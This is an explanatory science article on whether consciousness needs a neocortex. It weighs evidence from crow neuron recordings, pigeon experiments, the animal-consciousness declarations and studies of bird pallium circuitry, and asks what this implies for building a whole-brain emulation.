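# What bird, octopus and insect brains show about whether consciousness needs particular brain structures

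## The question and the three steps of the argument

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model detailed enough to reproduce the workings of a particular brain. An emulation of a retired teacher's brain, for example, would recall her pupils and answer questions about them as she would. Nobody has built one of a human brain, and anyone who tries will have to decide how much of the original to copy. Much of that decision concerns the neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian forebrain, whose cells lie mostly in six layers. Neuroscientists have long treated it as the part of the brain most likely to produce conscious experience. The builder could copy its layers and wiring, or write software that performs the same functions in a different way. If consciousness depends on the anatomy, an emulation that uses such software might answer questions as the teacher would without feeling anything.

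Birds, octopuses and insects are relevant to this choice because none of them has a neocortex. Birds have a pallium, the upper part of the vertebrate forebrain, which forms the cortex in mammals, but theirs consists mostly of unlayered clusters of cells. Octopuses and insects have no pallium. Yet all three show some of the signs researchers use to recognise consciousness, and many researchers have concluded that consciousness depends on what a brain does and not on particular anatomical parts.

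### Terms

Consciousness here means having subjective experience of any kind, such as seeing a red light or feeling a burn. It need not include thinking about oneself. Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives an example from his teens. He would sometimes twist an ankle while chasing a basketball and feel no pain until the play ended some seconds later. The pain was a conscious experience, but his nervous system's earlier response to the injury probably was not.

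A marker of consciousness is a behaviour or brain signal that accompanies conscious experience in humans and that researchers use as evidence of it in others. The standard marker is a person's report, such as "I saw it". A marker can be absent despite consciousness or present without it. For example, a patient with locked-in syndrome is conscious but can barely move, and people do many things, including some quite clever ones, without being aware of them.

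The functional role of a part or process is what it does in a system, described by its causes and effects rather than by what it is made of. A thermostat's functional role is to switch the heating on when the room cools, whether it contains a strip of metal or a chip.

Three functions recur in work on animal consciousness. Integration combines information from different senses, memory and the body to guide behaviour, as when a diner sees oysters, remembers last week's illness and orders soup. Selection picks one content or action over its competitors, as when a guest at a loud party follows one voice and misses the rest. Valuation treats states or outcomes as good or bad and weighs them against each other. A bather does this when crossing hot sand to reach the water. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), the Swedish neuroscientist Björn Merker put the three together. He proposed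 that to act well in real time, a brain has to relate its choice of target, its choice of action and its current motives to one another.

### Why the neocortex became the main candidate

The argument that consciousness needs a cortex began with animal experiments and became persuasive with evidence from people. Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, trace it to the French physician Marie Jean Pierre Flourens, who cut away parts of the brains of various vertebrates in the nineteenth century and concluded that perception takes place in the cerebral lobes. Some decades later, Friedrich Goltz removed the forebrains of frogs. The frogs no longer reacted to the sight of prey, even when starving, and sat motionless for long periods. Goltz also recognised that the method was flawed because an experimenter observes only movements. A missing response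 may suggest a missing feeling, but a response does not show whether the animal feels anything.

Studying humans helped with this problem because they can say what they feel. In the twentieth century, surgeons stimulated the cortex of awake patients, who described what they experienced. Soldiers who came back from the world wars with shrapnel in particular patches of cortex had lost particular sensations. Damage to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head, causes blindness, and damage to certain areas further along the visual pathway impairs the experience of colour.

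Some people with a damaged visual cortex still respond to things they insist they cannot see. This condition, blindsight, suggests that the older pathways beneath the cortex can steer behaviour without producing any experience. Studies of healthy vision also suggest that experience depends on the cortex. The first rush of activity through the visual cortex seems to pass unnoticed, and people report seeing something only once feedback loops within the cortex have started, as Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* recounted in May 2026. By then, many specialists were debating which part of the cortex mattered. Koch, Massimini and colleagues (2016), in *Neural correlates of consciousness*, placed the anatomical correlates mainly in a "hot zone" towards the back, while others favoured the front.

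Almost all of this evidence rests on what people can report. If a process deep in the brain produced an experience that the patient could not notice or describe, researchers using any of these methods would class that process as unconscious. Muehlhauser raises this possibility, which weakens the inference from the cortex being associated with reportable experience to it being associated with experience in general.

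Muehlhauser calls the stronger claim the "cortex-required view", which holds that a creature without a cortex, or without some particular part of it, cannot be conscious. People grouped under this view have rather different requirements. In *Why fish do not feel pain*, Key (2016) listed structural features of the human brain region that he holds responsible for felt pain, including its cell arrangement, local circuits and connections, and ruled fish out because they lack them. Matthias Michel, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts that birds are conscious because he regards their pallium as functionally equivalent to the cortex, but he excludes fish and insects. Key and his co-authors wrote in 2021 that the cortex is necessary in humans, but that other animals have to be compared by information-processing tasks rather than by brain regions. The builder of an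 emulation would have to copy the cortex's layers only if consciousness required the anatomy itself. Michel's position would allow a substitute that performed the same function.

The main human evidence against the view comes from children with hydranencephaly, a rare condition in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres. In 2004 Merker spent a week at Disney World with five families whose children had it. The children giggled, played with toys and reacted emotionally to events around them. In a later survey of 108 caregivers, which Muehlhauser cites, 94% thought their child could feel pain.

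Muehlhauser gives three reasons for caution. The children cannot describe any experience, most of them have some cortex left, and a brain that develops without a full cortex may move functions to unusual places. Key and colleagues add that many such responses are reflexes, which also occur in adults under ether.

Other researchers think the exceptions suggest that consciousness depends on a different part of the brain. In *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness* (2023), the neuroscientist Peter Coppola compared evidence from brain imaging, stimulation and injury across the whole brain. He found that damage almost anywhere can change experience, but that only damage to the oldest regions seems to abolish it. He also re-examined the clinical cases in which destruction of the whole cortex supposedly caused coma. The damage in those cases had metabolic or toxic causes, so it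 may well have reached deeper structures too.

Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026), in *When does consciousness arise?*, call the usual assumption "corticocentric" and place the foundation of consciousness in the upper brainstem. On their account, one network there keeps the brain awake, and a neighbouring structure, the periaqueductal gray, makes the waking state feel good or bad. Corticalists reply that the brainstem is like a power supply, which consciousness needs but does not arise in.

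The human evidence does not show which of these positions is right, and even if it did, it could not settle the question for other animals. Muehlhauser points out that functions critical to consciousness may have moved from older structures into the cortex as the mammalian brain evolved, in which case a human would need a cortex to be conscious even though a frog would not.

### The two declarations

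In recent years, groups of scientists have signed two statements about which animals are conscious. The statements differ quite a lot on birds, octopuses and insects, though people often cite them as if they were equivalent.

The neuroscientist Philip Low wrote *The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness*, which participants in a memorial conference for Francis Crick signed in Cambridge on 7 July 2012. It states that lacking a neocortex "does not appear to preclude an organism from experiencing affective states", that is, emotions and other states that feel good or bad. Its closing statement credits all mammals and birds, and "many other creatures, including octopuses", with the neurological substrates that generate consciousness. The declaration also describes "near human-like levels of consciousness" in African grey parrots. Insects do not appear in the closing statement, but an earlier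 passage mentions them alongside cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish), noting that circuits supporting attentiveness, sleep and decision making seem to go back to the early invertebrates. An animal could have all of those circuits without feeling anything.

The philosophers Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo led the work on *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, which they launched at New York University on 19 April 2024. Its signatories saw "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in birds and in mammals other than humans. They saw "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and in many invertebrates, including at minimum cephalopods, decapod crustaceans such as crabs, and insects. They added that it is irresponsible to ignore such a possibility in decisions that affect the animal.

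Between 2012 and 2024, the octopus moved from the same category as birds to a more cautious one, where insects joined it. Neither text states that insects are conscious, although the headline of Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024) could give that impression. Nearly 600 people had signed the New York text by May 2026. That number is a fair measure of how far opinion has moved, but it adds no evidence. Some specialists object even to the cautious wording. A researcher writing in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, called it a "broad overstatement" that could harm research.

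### Three theories and what each requires of a brain

Getting from "this animal may be conscious" to "this is what its brain must be doing" requires a theory of consciousness. Three theories matter most for the animal evidence, and Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025) checked the bird brain against all three in *Conscious birds*.

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars first proposed, holds that many specialised processors in the brain handle routine work in parallel and without consciousness. When a situation is new, the brain selects information from some of them and broadcasts it to the rest, and this broadcast makes the information conscious. In the neuronal version of the theory, the broadcast begins with "ignition", a sudden spread of activity through neurons with long-range connections. A conscious brain would therefore need local modules, a core of densely interconnected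 hubs, and signals running in both directions between them. In humans, the proposed hubs lie mainly in frontal and parietal cortex. *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* makes clear that the theory depends on whether information is available across the brain, not on any particular area.

Recurrent processing theory requires less. When light reaches the eye, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas, and on this theory nothing is yet conscious. Experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones, forming loops of activity. The brain therefore needs both forward and backward connections along its sensory pathways, and has to use both during perception. Loops within the sensory areas are enough for "seeing". If the loops extend to the prefrontal areas, the result is "knowing", and the subject can hold what it saw in memory and report it. So an animal might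 see something without being able to report it, and its failure to report would be only weak evidence that it had no experience.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory by starting with the properties of experience and asking what kind of physical system could have them. The theory's central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much more information a system generates as a whole than its parts do independently. On this account, a conscious brain needs a physical structure whose parts affect one another so much that dividing it would lose some of this information. Proponents expect a high Φ from the grid-like wiring of the posterior cortex and a low one from the cerebellum, which works in separate modules.

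Calculating Φ for a real brain is impractical, so researchers instead send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the response is. Nobody had tried this on a bird when Maldarelli and Güntürkün wrote. The theory's proponents doubt that a simulated brain would feel anything, because Φ is a property of the physical device and not of the program it runs.

### The family tree

How much a bird or an octopus can reveal about the requirements for consciousness depends on how it is related to mammals. In outline:

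- The last common ancestor of all four groups lived more than 500 million years ago.
  - One line led to the vertebrates. About 320 million years ago it divided into the ancestors of
    - mammals
    - reptiles and birds
  - Another line led to many of the invertebrates, among them
    - molluscs, including octopuses
    - arthropods, including insects

The mammalian cortex began to evolve some 300 million years ago, after the ancestors of birds had split from those of mammals. The brainstem and other deep structures of the vertebrate brain date from the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. Birds and mammals therefore inherited the same deep structures and the same basic pallium, then evolved different structures on top of them. Octopus and insect brains do not share this plan.

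A trait that evolved separately in several lineages provides several independent cases to compare. Octopuses and humans both have eyes with a lens that focuses light onto a sheet of light-sensitive cells, and the two lineages evolved these eyes separately. Biologists call this convergent evolution, and it suggests that this design is a good way to form an image in any animal. If both lineages had inherited the eye from a common ancestor, the resemblance might only reflect that shared descent. Similarly, if consciousness arose independently in brains built on different plans, whatever those brains have in common is a good candidate for what consciousness requires.

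Birds are an awkward case because their consciousness may not have evolved independently of mammals'. The Cambridge signatories called birds a striking example of "parallel evolution of consciousness", but in the same paragraph wrote that the emotional networks and cognitive circuits of birds and mammals are far more homologous, meaning inherited from a common ancestor, than people had thought. If birds owe their consciousness to something that ancestor already had 320 million years ago, they still show that a neocortex is unnecessary, but not that the inherited part can be replaced. Octopuses and insects would be much better independent cases, but their consciousness is the least certain.

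### The argument

The reasoning that leads from these animals to an emulation has three steps.

1. Some animals without a neocortex are conscious, so a neocortex is not necessary for consciousness. Birds carry most of the weight here, partly because of recordings from crows in which forebrain neurons followed what the bird reported seeing. Octopuses and insects would extend the point to brains with no pallium at all.

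2. What conscious animals share is a set of functions, so the functions are what matter. Their brains differ in layout, in cell types and in size, but they all integrate information, select among contents and actions, and assign value to outcomes. This step draws on multiple realizability, the thesis that different physical structures can produce one kind of mental state.

3. A computer that performs those functions would be conscious too. The premise behind this step is functionalism, which Muehlhauser states plainly: anything that carries out the right kind of information processing is conscious, regardless of what it is made of.

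If we accept all three steps, the builder of the emulation can leave out the six layers of the neocortex, or any other piece of anatomy, as long as whatever replaces them integrates, selects and values as the original did. Accepting only the claim about the neocortex means that some animals can be conscious without one, but it leaves open which structures a human brain, or a copy of one, needs for consciousness.

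## Crows that report what they saw

The first step of the argument depends on an animal being conscious without a neocortex, and the evidence for this comes largely from two carrion crows at the University of Tübingen. In *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020) describe how they trained the crows to report whether they had seen a faint grey square, and recorded from single neurons in the birds' forebrains during the task. The activity of some of these neurons varied with the crow's report rather than the brightness of the square. Researchers treat the same pattern as a marker of consciousness in monkeys and people, and Nieder and his colleagues argue that it is one in birds too.

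The method depends on keeping the stimulus constant while the experience changes. Comparing a bright picture with a blank screen would reveal little, because the light reaching the eye also differs. Faint stimuli avoid this problem. In a hearing test, a patient may press the button for a very quiet tone, then miss the same tone when it is played again. If a neuron reliably fires differently when the patient hears the tone than when they miss it, the tone cannot be the reason.

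### The task

Wagener and Nieder (2024), who reanalysed the recordings in *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*, describe the procedure in detail. Each crow sat on a perch in a dark chamber, facing a screen. A light barrier tracked a small reflector on its head. When a white cross appeared, the crow could start a trial by moving its head into position, and it then had to keep still until it was time to answer. If it moved early, the trial did not count. Each trial ran as follows:

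1. The screen stayed black for 0.6 seconds.
2. On half of the trials, a grey square appeared for 0.3 seconds. On the other half, the screen stayed black.
3. The screen was black for another 2.5 seconds.
4. A red or blue square appeared, and its colour told the crow how to answer.

| | Red cue | Blue cue |
|---|---|---|
| Crow saw the grey square | Move the head | Keep still |
| Crow saw nothing | Keep still | Move the head |

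The crows got a birdseed pellet or a mealworm for each correct answer. The researchers showed the grey square at five strengths, adjusted to each bird's eyesight. The crows detected the two brightest almost every time but reported the two faintest only about half the time. The experiment depends on these near-threshold trials. The two birds completed about 41,000 trials over 78 sessions.

The coloured cue separates seeing from planning a movement. If the crow nodded whenever it saw the grey square, a neuron that fired before each nod might only be preparing the nod. But the cue's colour varies unpredictably from trial to trial, so until it appears, a crow that has seen the square can't know whether to prepare to nod or keep still. If a neuron's activity during the delay differs between "seen" and "not seen" trials, movement planning therefore can't explain the difference. Onur Güntürkün,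 a neuroscientist at Bochum who took no part in the experiment, agreed in a commentary, *The conscious crow* (2021).

### From the brightness of the square to the crow's report

The team used electrodes to record from 480 neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), a forebrain area similar in function to the mammalian prefrontal cortex but without layers. They did not select the neurons for any role in the task. They found 262 "task-selective" neurons, which fired differently when the crow reported a clearly visible square than when it correctly reported nothing. Some of these might have responded only to light, so the researchers then compared near-threshold trials in which the crow reported the square (hits) with those in which it did not (misses).

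Of the 155 neurons that were selective around the time the square appeared, 21 (14%) followed the crow's report. Of the 165 that were selective during the delay, 47 (28%) did. Some neurons belong to both groups, so the two totals add up to more than 262. By chance alone, about one neuron in 20 would pass the statistical test, or roughly eight in each period, so the delay figure in particular is far above chance. Most of the selective neurons did not measurably follow the report in either period.

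While the square was on the screen, activity in the NCL depended mainly on its brightness. Nieder (2021), in *Consciousness without cortex*, writes that from a few hundred milliseconds after the square appeared, activity depended increasingly on what the crow would later report. By the end of the delay, brightness had no detectable influence. Most individual neurons were selective only briefly, but together they covered the whole delay.

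Some neurons also responded during false alarms, when the screen stayed black but the crow reported a square. There was no square to see, so the signal driving these responses came from inside the crow's brain.

### How closely one neuron follows the report

The researchers measured the link between a neuron and the report using choice probability, the chance that the neuron fired more on a randomly chosen hit than on a randomly chosen miss. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron's firing predicts the report no better than chance, and 1 means that it predicts the report perfectly.

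Suppose, for example, that a neuron fired 4, 6 and 9 times on three hits, and 3, 5 and 7 times on three misses. There are nine ways to pair a hit with a miss. The count of 4 is higher than one of the miss counts, 6 is higher than two, and 9 is higher than all three. The hit has the higher count in six of the nine pairs, so the choice probability is 6/9, or about 0.67.

The real averages were close to this. Neurons that followed the report while the square was on the screen averaged 0.67, and those that followed it during the delay averaged about 0.65. (For neurons that fired more on misses, the researchers flipped the scale.) Someone using one such neuron's activity to guess which of two trials was the hit would be right about two times in three.

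These averages are somewhat inflated because the researchers selected the neurons partly for having a choice probability above chance. The false alarms are a fairer test because they were not used in the selection. When Wagener and Nieder compared false alarms with trials in which the crow correctly reported nothing, the delay neurons' average choice probability was 0.54 to 0.56, which is reliably but only slightly above chance.

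Groups of neurons gave clearer results. Wagener and Nieder used their activity to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort patterns, to tell hits from misses on the near-threshold trials. They then tested it on trials with a bright square or no square. It was most accurate shortly after the square appeared and again towards the end of the delay. This suggests that the crow's neural activity was similar when it barely saw the square and when it saw a bright one.

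### Neurons for "not seen"

Wagener and Nieder found that some of the crows' neurons ("yes" neurons) fired more when the bird reported a square, and others ("no" neurons) fired more when it reported nothing. Earlier studies had mostly assumed that the brain represents a stimulus by raising the activity of certain neurons, which stay at rest when the subject sees nothing. During the delay, there were 19 "yes" neurons and 28 "no" neurons. While the square was on the screen, there were 17 "no" neurons but only three "yes" neurons, too few for their averages to be reliable.

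The "yes" neurons responded after 179 milliseconds on average, and the "no" neurons after 408. The delay makes sense, because nothing marks the moment when a square fails to appear. Wagener and Nieder think the "no" neurons exist because the crow got food for correctly reporting "nothing", which made "nothing" a category worth representing. No incoming light could have excited these neurons, so some process within the brain must have, and the researchers do not yet know how it works.

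Primates have similar neurons. In macaques trained to report faint stimuli, some prefrontal neurons fire more when the monkey misses the stimulus, mostly during the delay that follows. In a study of people with epilepsy who were trying to detect weak vibrations, some parietal cortex neurons also responded more strongly to the vibrations the patients missed. Crows can therefore represent absence in much the same way as primates, even though they lack a layered cortex.

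Both crow papers analyse the same recordings from the same two birds, so the 2024 paper adds detail to the first result but does not replicate it. The large number of trials makes it fairly certain that the effect was real in these crows, but it is much weaker evidence of how common the effect is among crows, let alone other bird species.

### The same pattern in monkeys

Nieder compares the crows with macaques that van Vugt and colleagues studied in 2018. Like the crows, the monkeys sometimes noticed a faint stimulus and sometimes missed it. The researchers recorded from two visual areas, V1 and V4, and from the prefrontal cortex. The stimulus produced activity in the visual areas whether or not the monkey noticed it. In the prefrontal cortex, only the stimuli that the monkey noticed set off sudden, strong and lasting activity, the "ignition" that global workspace theory predicts.

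The crow recordings resemble the prefrontal part of this result, so they support one half of the ignition account. They include nothing to compare with V1 and V4, because the electrodes were all in the NCL. If global workspace theory applies to birds, an unseen square should still produce activity in the crow's visual areas, but only a seen one should produce activity that reaches the NCL and spreads from there. Nieder acknowledges that testing this would require recording from several areas at once, so the broadcast is still a guess.

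Güntürkün argues that if researchers accept this kind of activity as a marker in primates, they should accept it in crows. That seems right as far as the recordings go. But the inference is stronger for monkeys, because their prefrontal cortex shares its ancestry and much of its structure with ours, and we can describe our experiences. For crows, the inference has to rely on the resemblance in activity and behaviour. Still, rejecting it just because the NCL is not a cortex would assume that consciousness needs a cortex, which is the point in dispute.

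The recordings also cannot show whether birds and mammals evolved consciousness separately or inherited it from their common ancestor. The 2020 paper left both possibilities open. A year later Nieder favoured separate origins. He argued that if the common ancestor had been conscious, we would expect all living reptiles to be conscious too, but nobody had clearly demonstrated behavioural signs such as explicit working memory in reptiles. This is a fairly weak reason, since it may only be that few people have looked for such signs. Maldarelli and Güntürkün considered it too early to decide.

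### Decisions about moving dots

In October 2026, Philipp Schmidbauer and Andreas Nieder published a different crow experiment in *Science*. Two crows watched white dots on a black screen and pecked left or right to show which way the dots were moving. Some of the dots moved together and the rest moved at random. When 3% of the dots moved together, the crows chose correctly 56 to 57% of the time, according to Daily Baltic's *Carrion crows make decisions twice as fast as primates* (2026). When the motion was clear, they were right almost every time.

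The crows took an average of 235 milliseconds to judge the motion and respond, about half as long as humans and monkeys, according to the university's press release *Krähen entscheiden doppelt so schnell wie Menschen und Affen* (2026), on the German science news service idw. The comparison is loose because the human times come from earlier studies, as Live Science reported in *Crows may make lightning-fast decisions, sometimes twice as fast as humans* (2026).

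Psychologists often model such decisions as a running tally. Each moment of motion adds a little evidence for left or right, and the animal responds when the tally reaches a fixed level, the decision bound. The tally grows faster when the motion is stronger. Activity in the crows' NCL fitted this model well. About 70 milliseconds after the dots appeared, the activity for leftward and rightward motion began to differ. The activity then climbed until it reached the bound and the crow responded.

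In the conference abstract *Neurons in the crow NCL accumulate evidence during rapid decision-making*, Schmidbauer (2026) adds that the neurons' firing rates depended on the strength of the motion but reached a consistent level when the crow began its response. The neurons' firing also predicted the crow's choice when the crow was wrong, and when all the dots moved at random and there was no correct answer.

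This is good evidence of selection, because one of two competing answers wins even when nothing on the screen favours it. Researchers have found similar activity in the primate cortex over decades of work, so the crow result suggests that an unlayered brain area can select in much the same way. Nieder told Live Science that evolution may have independently reached similar solutions "to the same computational problem". This is relevant to the second step of the argument, which is about the functions that different brains share.

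This result does not show that the crow experienced the dots. A short computer program can add up evidence and stop at a threshold, and people with blindsight can respond correctly to things they seem not to experience. The experiment also lacked the late cue that made the earlier one informative, so a crow that judged the motion to be leftward could immediately start preparing to peck left. Some of the climbing activity may have been that preparation.

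Timing is another reason for caution. In the experiment with the grey square, activity in the NCL took a few hundred milliseconds to shift from reflecting the brightness of the stimulus to reflecting the crow's report. In the dot experiment, the crow had usually responded by then. If only the later activity accompanies experience, the crow may have made some of these decisions before it was conscious of the dots. The two tasks are too different for a firm comparison, but the speed of the decisions does not strengthen the case for experience.

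### Pigeons and ambiguous motion

The crow experiments used weak or noisy stimuli. An experience can also change while the stimulus stays the same if the stimulus is clear but has two interpretations. The Necker cube, for example, is a line drawing that seems to face first one way and then the other. In a 2000 study that Maldarelli and Güntürkün discuss, Vetter, Haynes and Pfaff showed pigeons spots of light flashing in a pattern that could appear to move either horizontally or vertically. The pigeons reported which way the spots seemed to move, and their answers alternated over time, much as a person's would.

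Maldarelli and Güntürkün think the two interpretations were competing to enter the pigeon's consciousness. The result has an advantage over the crow experiment, because the lights were too visible for a pigeon to miss. But it also fits a simpler explanation. A visual system that has to settle on one interpretation, and whose response to it weakens over time, would alternate between the two whether or not it produced any experience. Researchers have found this kind of alternation in animals from primates to insects, so anyone who treats it as strong evidence that pigeons are conscious would have to treat it as similarly strong evidence for flies.

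### Experience, memory or report

The main objection to the crow experiment is that the neurons may have been storing an answer rather than producing or reflecting an experience. The crow had to remember "yes" or "no" for 2.5 seconds, and NCL neurons also stay active during the delay in ordinary memory tasks. The timing fits this explanation. The link between the neurons' activity and the crow's report was weakest while the square was on the screen, when the crow would have been seeing it, and grew stronger as the moment to answer approached.

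A burglar alarm shows why internal activity that predicts a report is not enough to show that a system sees anything. If the alarm's sensor is slightly noisy, the same faint movement will trigger it on one night and not on the next. A technician could find a component whose voltage predicts better than the movement does whether the alarm will sound, and whose voltage also rises before false alarms. Nobody would conclude from this that the alarm sees burglars. The crow's neurons are part of a far richer system, but both systems have internal activity linked to the eventual report.

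The "no" neurons make this objection harder to dismiss. Wagener and Nieder place the "no" signal in a "postsensory, cognitive processing stage" and suggest that it represents a category the crows learned to use through rewards. If so, the "yes" neurons might also represent a learned answer. The researchers think both groups reflect subjective states, but the recordings are consistent with either interpretation.

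Their first reply is that the late cue prevented the crows from preparing a response. This is a good answer to the explanation based on movement, but not to the one based on memory, because a crow can store "I saw it" without knowing whether it will have to nod. Their second reply is that in monkeys that did not have to report anything, some neurons still followed what the monkey was presumably seeing. This is better evidence against the memory explanation, at least in monkeys, because an animal with no answer to give has no reason to store one. A similar experiment with crows would show whether the same holds for the NCL.

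Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Nieder defines sensory consciousness as "the awareness and ability to report subjective experiences", and he regards robust working memory as a sign of it. By that definition, a brain signal that keeps what a crow saw available for a later report is close to what he was looking for. If consciousness means any experience at all, the ability to report is only evidence of consciousness.

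The theories of consciousness divide along similar lines, and Maldarelli and Güntürkün conclude that the crow results are compatible with all three of the main ones:

- Global workspace theory would treat the NCL activity as a correlate of consciousness, since it resembles ignition.
- Recurrent processing theory would count it as "knowing", provided that signals were also flowing back to earlier areas.
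- Integrated information theory would treat it as activity related to the task, unless measurements showed that the tissue had a high enough Φ.

If recurrent processing theory is right that loops in the visual areas are enough for seeing, the crow may have seen some of the squares it failed to report. Comparing hits with misses would then separate the squares the crow could report from those it could not, and it might have seen squares in both groups.

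Nobody has yet switched these neurons off to test whether the crow's experience depends on them. Maldarelli and Güntürkün suggest using optogenetics to control the feedback signals that are essential according to recurrent processing theory. This technique makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that researchers can turn them on or off. It could also help address the memory objection. If silencing the NCL during the delay made a crow forget the square, but the crow still responded normally when allowed to answer at once, the neurons would probably serve memory. If silencing feedback to the visual areas made the crow miss even bright squares, that would suggest the feedback has a role in perception, although the crow might have lost only its ability to report them.

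Two standard methods from human research would also help. In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different picture, and the viewer's experience switches between them. In flash suppression, a picture suddenly shown to one eye makes the picture in front of the other eye disappear. In both cases the viewer stops seeing a strong stimulus that is still in front of the eye, so a weak signal in a noisy detector cannot explain the result. When Maldarelli and Güntürkün wrote in 2025, nobody had tried either method on birds. It was also unclear whether birds would experience binocular rivalry, because their brains arrange visual information very differently from ours.

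## How far the bird forebrain differs from mammalian cortex

The crow recordings count against the need for a neocortex only if the bird forebrain differs from a neocortex in the way that matters for consciousness. For a long time, the difference looked enormous. The neocortex has layers parallel to its surface and columns of connected cells running through them. Signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, arrive mainly in layer 4 and pass to layers 2 and 3, which connect widely with other parts of the cortex. Layers 5 and 6 send most of the output to the rest of the brain. This circuit repeats across the neocortex with modest variations.

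The bird pallium, by contrast, looked like a collection of uniform lumps. Güntürkün (2021), in *Avian pallial circuits and cognition*, recalls that researchers had always seen this arrangement as inferior to the six-layered circuits of mammals. Anatomists divide most of it into four regions:

- The hyperpallium, at the top, handles sight and touch.
- The nidopallium receives sight, sound and touch from the face. The NCL, where the crow neurons followed the bird's report, is at the back of it.
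- The mesopallium lies between these two and exchanges signals with the sensory areas of the nidopallium.
- The arcopallium sends signals out to the parts of the brain that control movement.

All of these except the hyperpallium belong to a large ridge that bulges into one of the brain's fluid-filled cavities. Mammals have no obvious counterpart to it.

### Layers and columns in the sensory areas

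The older picture was wrong for much of the pallium. Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020), in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, first measured the direction of the nerve fibres. Many fibres have a fatty sheath whose regular molecular structure alters polarised light, and the effect depends on which way the fibre points. The team cut frozen pigeon brains into slices 0.06 millimetres thick and photographed each slice repeatedly while turning a polarising filter. They calculated the direction of the fibres at each point in three dimensions from how that point brightened and dimmed. They did the same with brain tissue from a rat, a vervet monkey and a human.

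In the hyperpallium and the sensory parts of the ridge, most fibres ran either along the borders between areas or straight across them, and only a few ran at 45 degrees to these two directions. Fibres in mammalian cortex form the same kind of grid.

Fibre directions do not show which cells connect to which, so the team also used tracers, substances that neurons take up and carry along their fibres. They placed crystals of one tracer on slices of brain kept alive in oxygenated fluid, and injected another into living birds. They used both pigeons and barn owls because the two are only distantly related, and a pattern found in both is less likely to be a peculiarity of one species. In the visual part of the ridge, they found this circuit:

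1. Signals from the thalamus arrive in a thin sheet of cells.
2. The sheet sends parallel bundles of fibres to a neighbouring strip of nidopallium and to the mesopallium above it.
3. Both of these areas send fibres back to the sheet.
4. Neurons in the strip also send long fibres sideways to neighbouring columns, to the NCL and to the arcopallium.

The circuits for hearing and for touch on the face followed the same plan, and the hyperpallium had a similar one. But they differ from the neocortical circuit. For example, the bird's input sheet receives much more feedback than layer 4 does, and it sends fibres directly to the striatum, a structure beneath the pallium.

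Stacho and colleagues describe the back of the nidopallium, including the NCL, as a mosaic in which fibres cross at right angles in some patches but not others. So the neurons whose activity tracked the crow's report are in a part of the pallium that lacks the regular layers and columns of the sensory areas.

Maldarelli and Güntürkün suggest a reason for the difference. Visual signals arrive as a map of the retina, and a flat sheet of cells preserves the map. Stacking several sheets is an efficient way to analyse every point on the map for edges, brightness and colour. An area that combines information from many sources has no single map to preserve. They conclude that layers help with sensory processing but are not necessary for conscious processing.

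That conclusion depends on experience arising at least partly in the NCL, which they state as a condition. Researchers recorded activity there that matched the crow's report, but the experience may have arisen elsewhere. According to recurrent processing theory, loops within the sensory areas are enough for seeing, and some researchers also place human experience mainly in the sensory regions towards the back of the cortex. Anyone who holds such a view can accept that crows are conscious and still think consciousness needs cortex-like circuits, because crows probably have them in their sensory areas. The discovery therefore makes birds much poorer evidence against the need for layers and columns of any kind, though they are still good evidence against the need for six layers.

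### Inherited or evolved twice

Birds are a separate case of a brain with such circuits only if the circuits evolved independently in birds and mammals. Stacho and colleagues thought both groups probably inherited them from a common ancestor, but could not rule out separate evolution. Three 2025 papers in *Science* addressed the question by examining how the neurons develop and which genes they use.

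*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo et al., 2025) compared chicks, geckos and mice. All three have a sensory circuit with three main kinds of neuron: input neurons that receive signals from the thalamus, integrating neurons that process them, and output neurons that send the result elsewhere. To find out when each kind forms, the team injected embryos with a chemical that cells take up while copying their DNA. Neurons that formed around the time of the injection kept the chemical, and the team later looked for them in the finished circuit.

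| Circuit | Order in which the neurons form |
|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | Output neurons first, then input, integrating neurons last |
| Gecko dorsal cortex | Output neurons first |
| Gecko ridge | Input neurons first |
| Chick ridge | Input neurons first; the last neurons to form stay out of the circuit |
| Chick hyperpallium | No fixed order |

The circuits also grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium. The neocortex comes from the dorsal (upper) part, whereas the nidopallium comes from the ventral (lower) part. In mammals, the ventral part mostly forms some of the amygdala and the piriform cortex, which processes smell. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the sensory circuits evolved separately and converged on a similar design.

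This inference depends on the assumption that an inherited circuit has to keep its way of developing. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but development can change while the finished structure stays much the same. The gecko results also rest on only two or three embryos at each stage, too few for statistics. The gecko's dorsal cortex forms in the same order as the mouse's, starting with the output neurons, so perhaps the common ancestor had this order too and birds lost it.

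Gene activity provides a second line of evidence. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, measured which genes were active in 91,829 individual cells from the adult chicken pallium. They mapped where each cell type occurred in the brain, then used three methods to compare the types with those of mice and lizards. They also analysed 142,429 cells from chick embryos at eight stages of development.

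The results differed sharply between the two main classes of neuron. Inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other cells, were much the same in chickens and mice, and nearly every chicken type had a clear match. But the proportions differed. One group that is numerous in the mammalian pallium made up only about 6% of the chicken's.

Excitatory neurons, which activate other cells and carry most long-distance signals, had diverged much more. Those in and around the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, were similar in all three animals, but those elsewhere had few good matches. Some cells in the nidopallium most resembled neurons in the mouse's piriform cortex, which fits the embryonic evidence.

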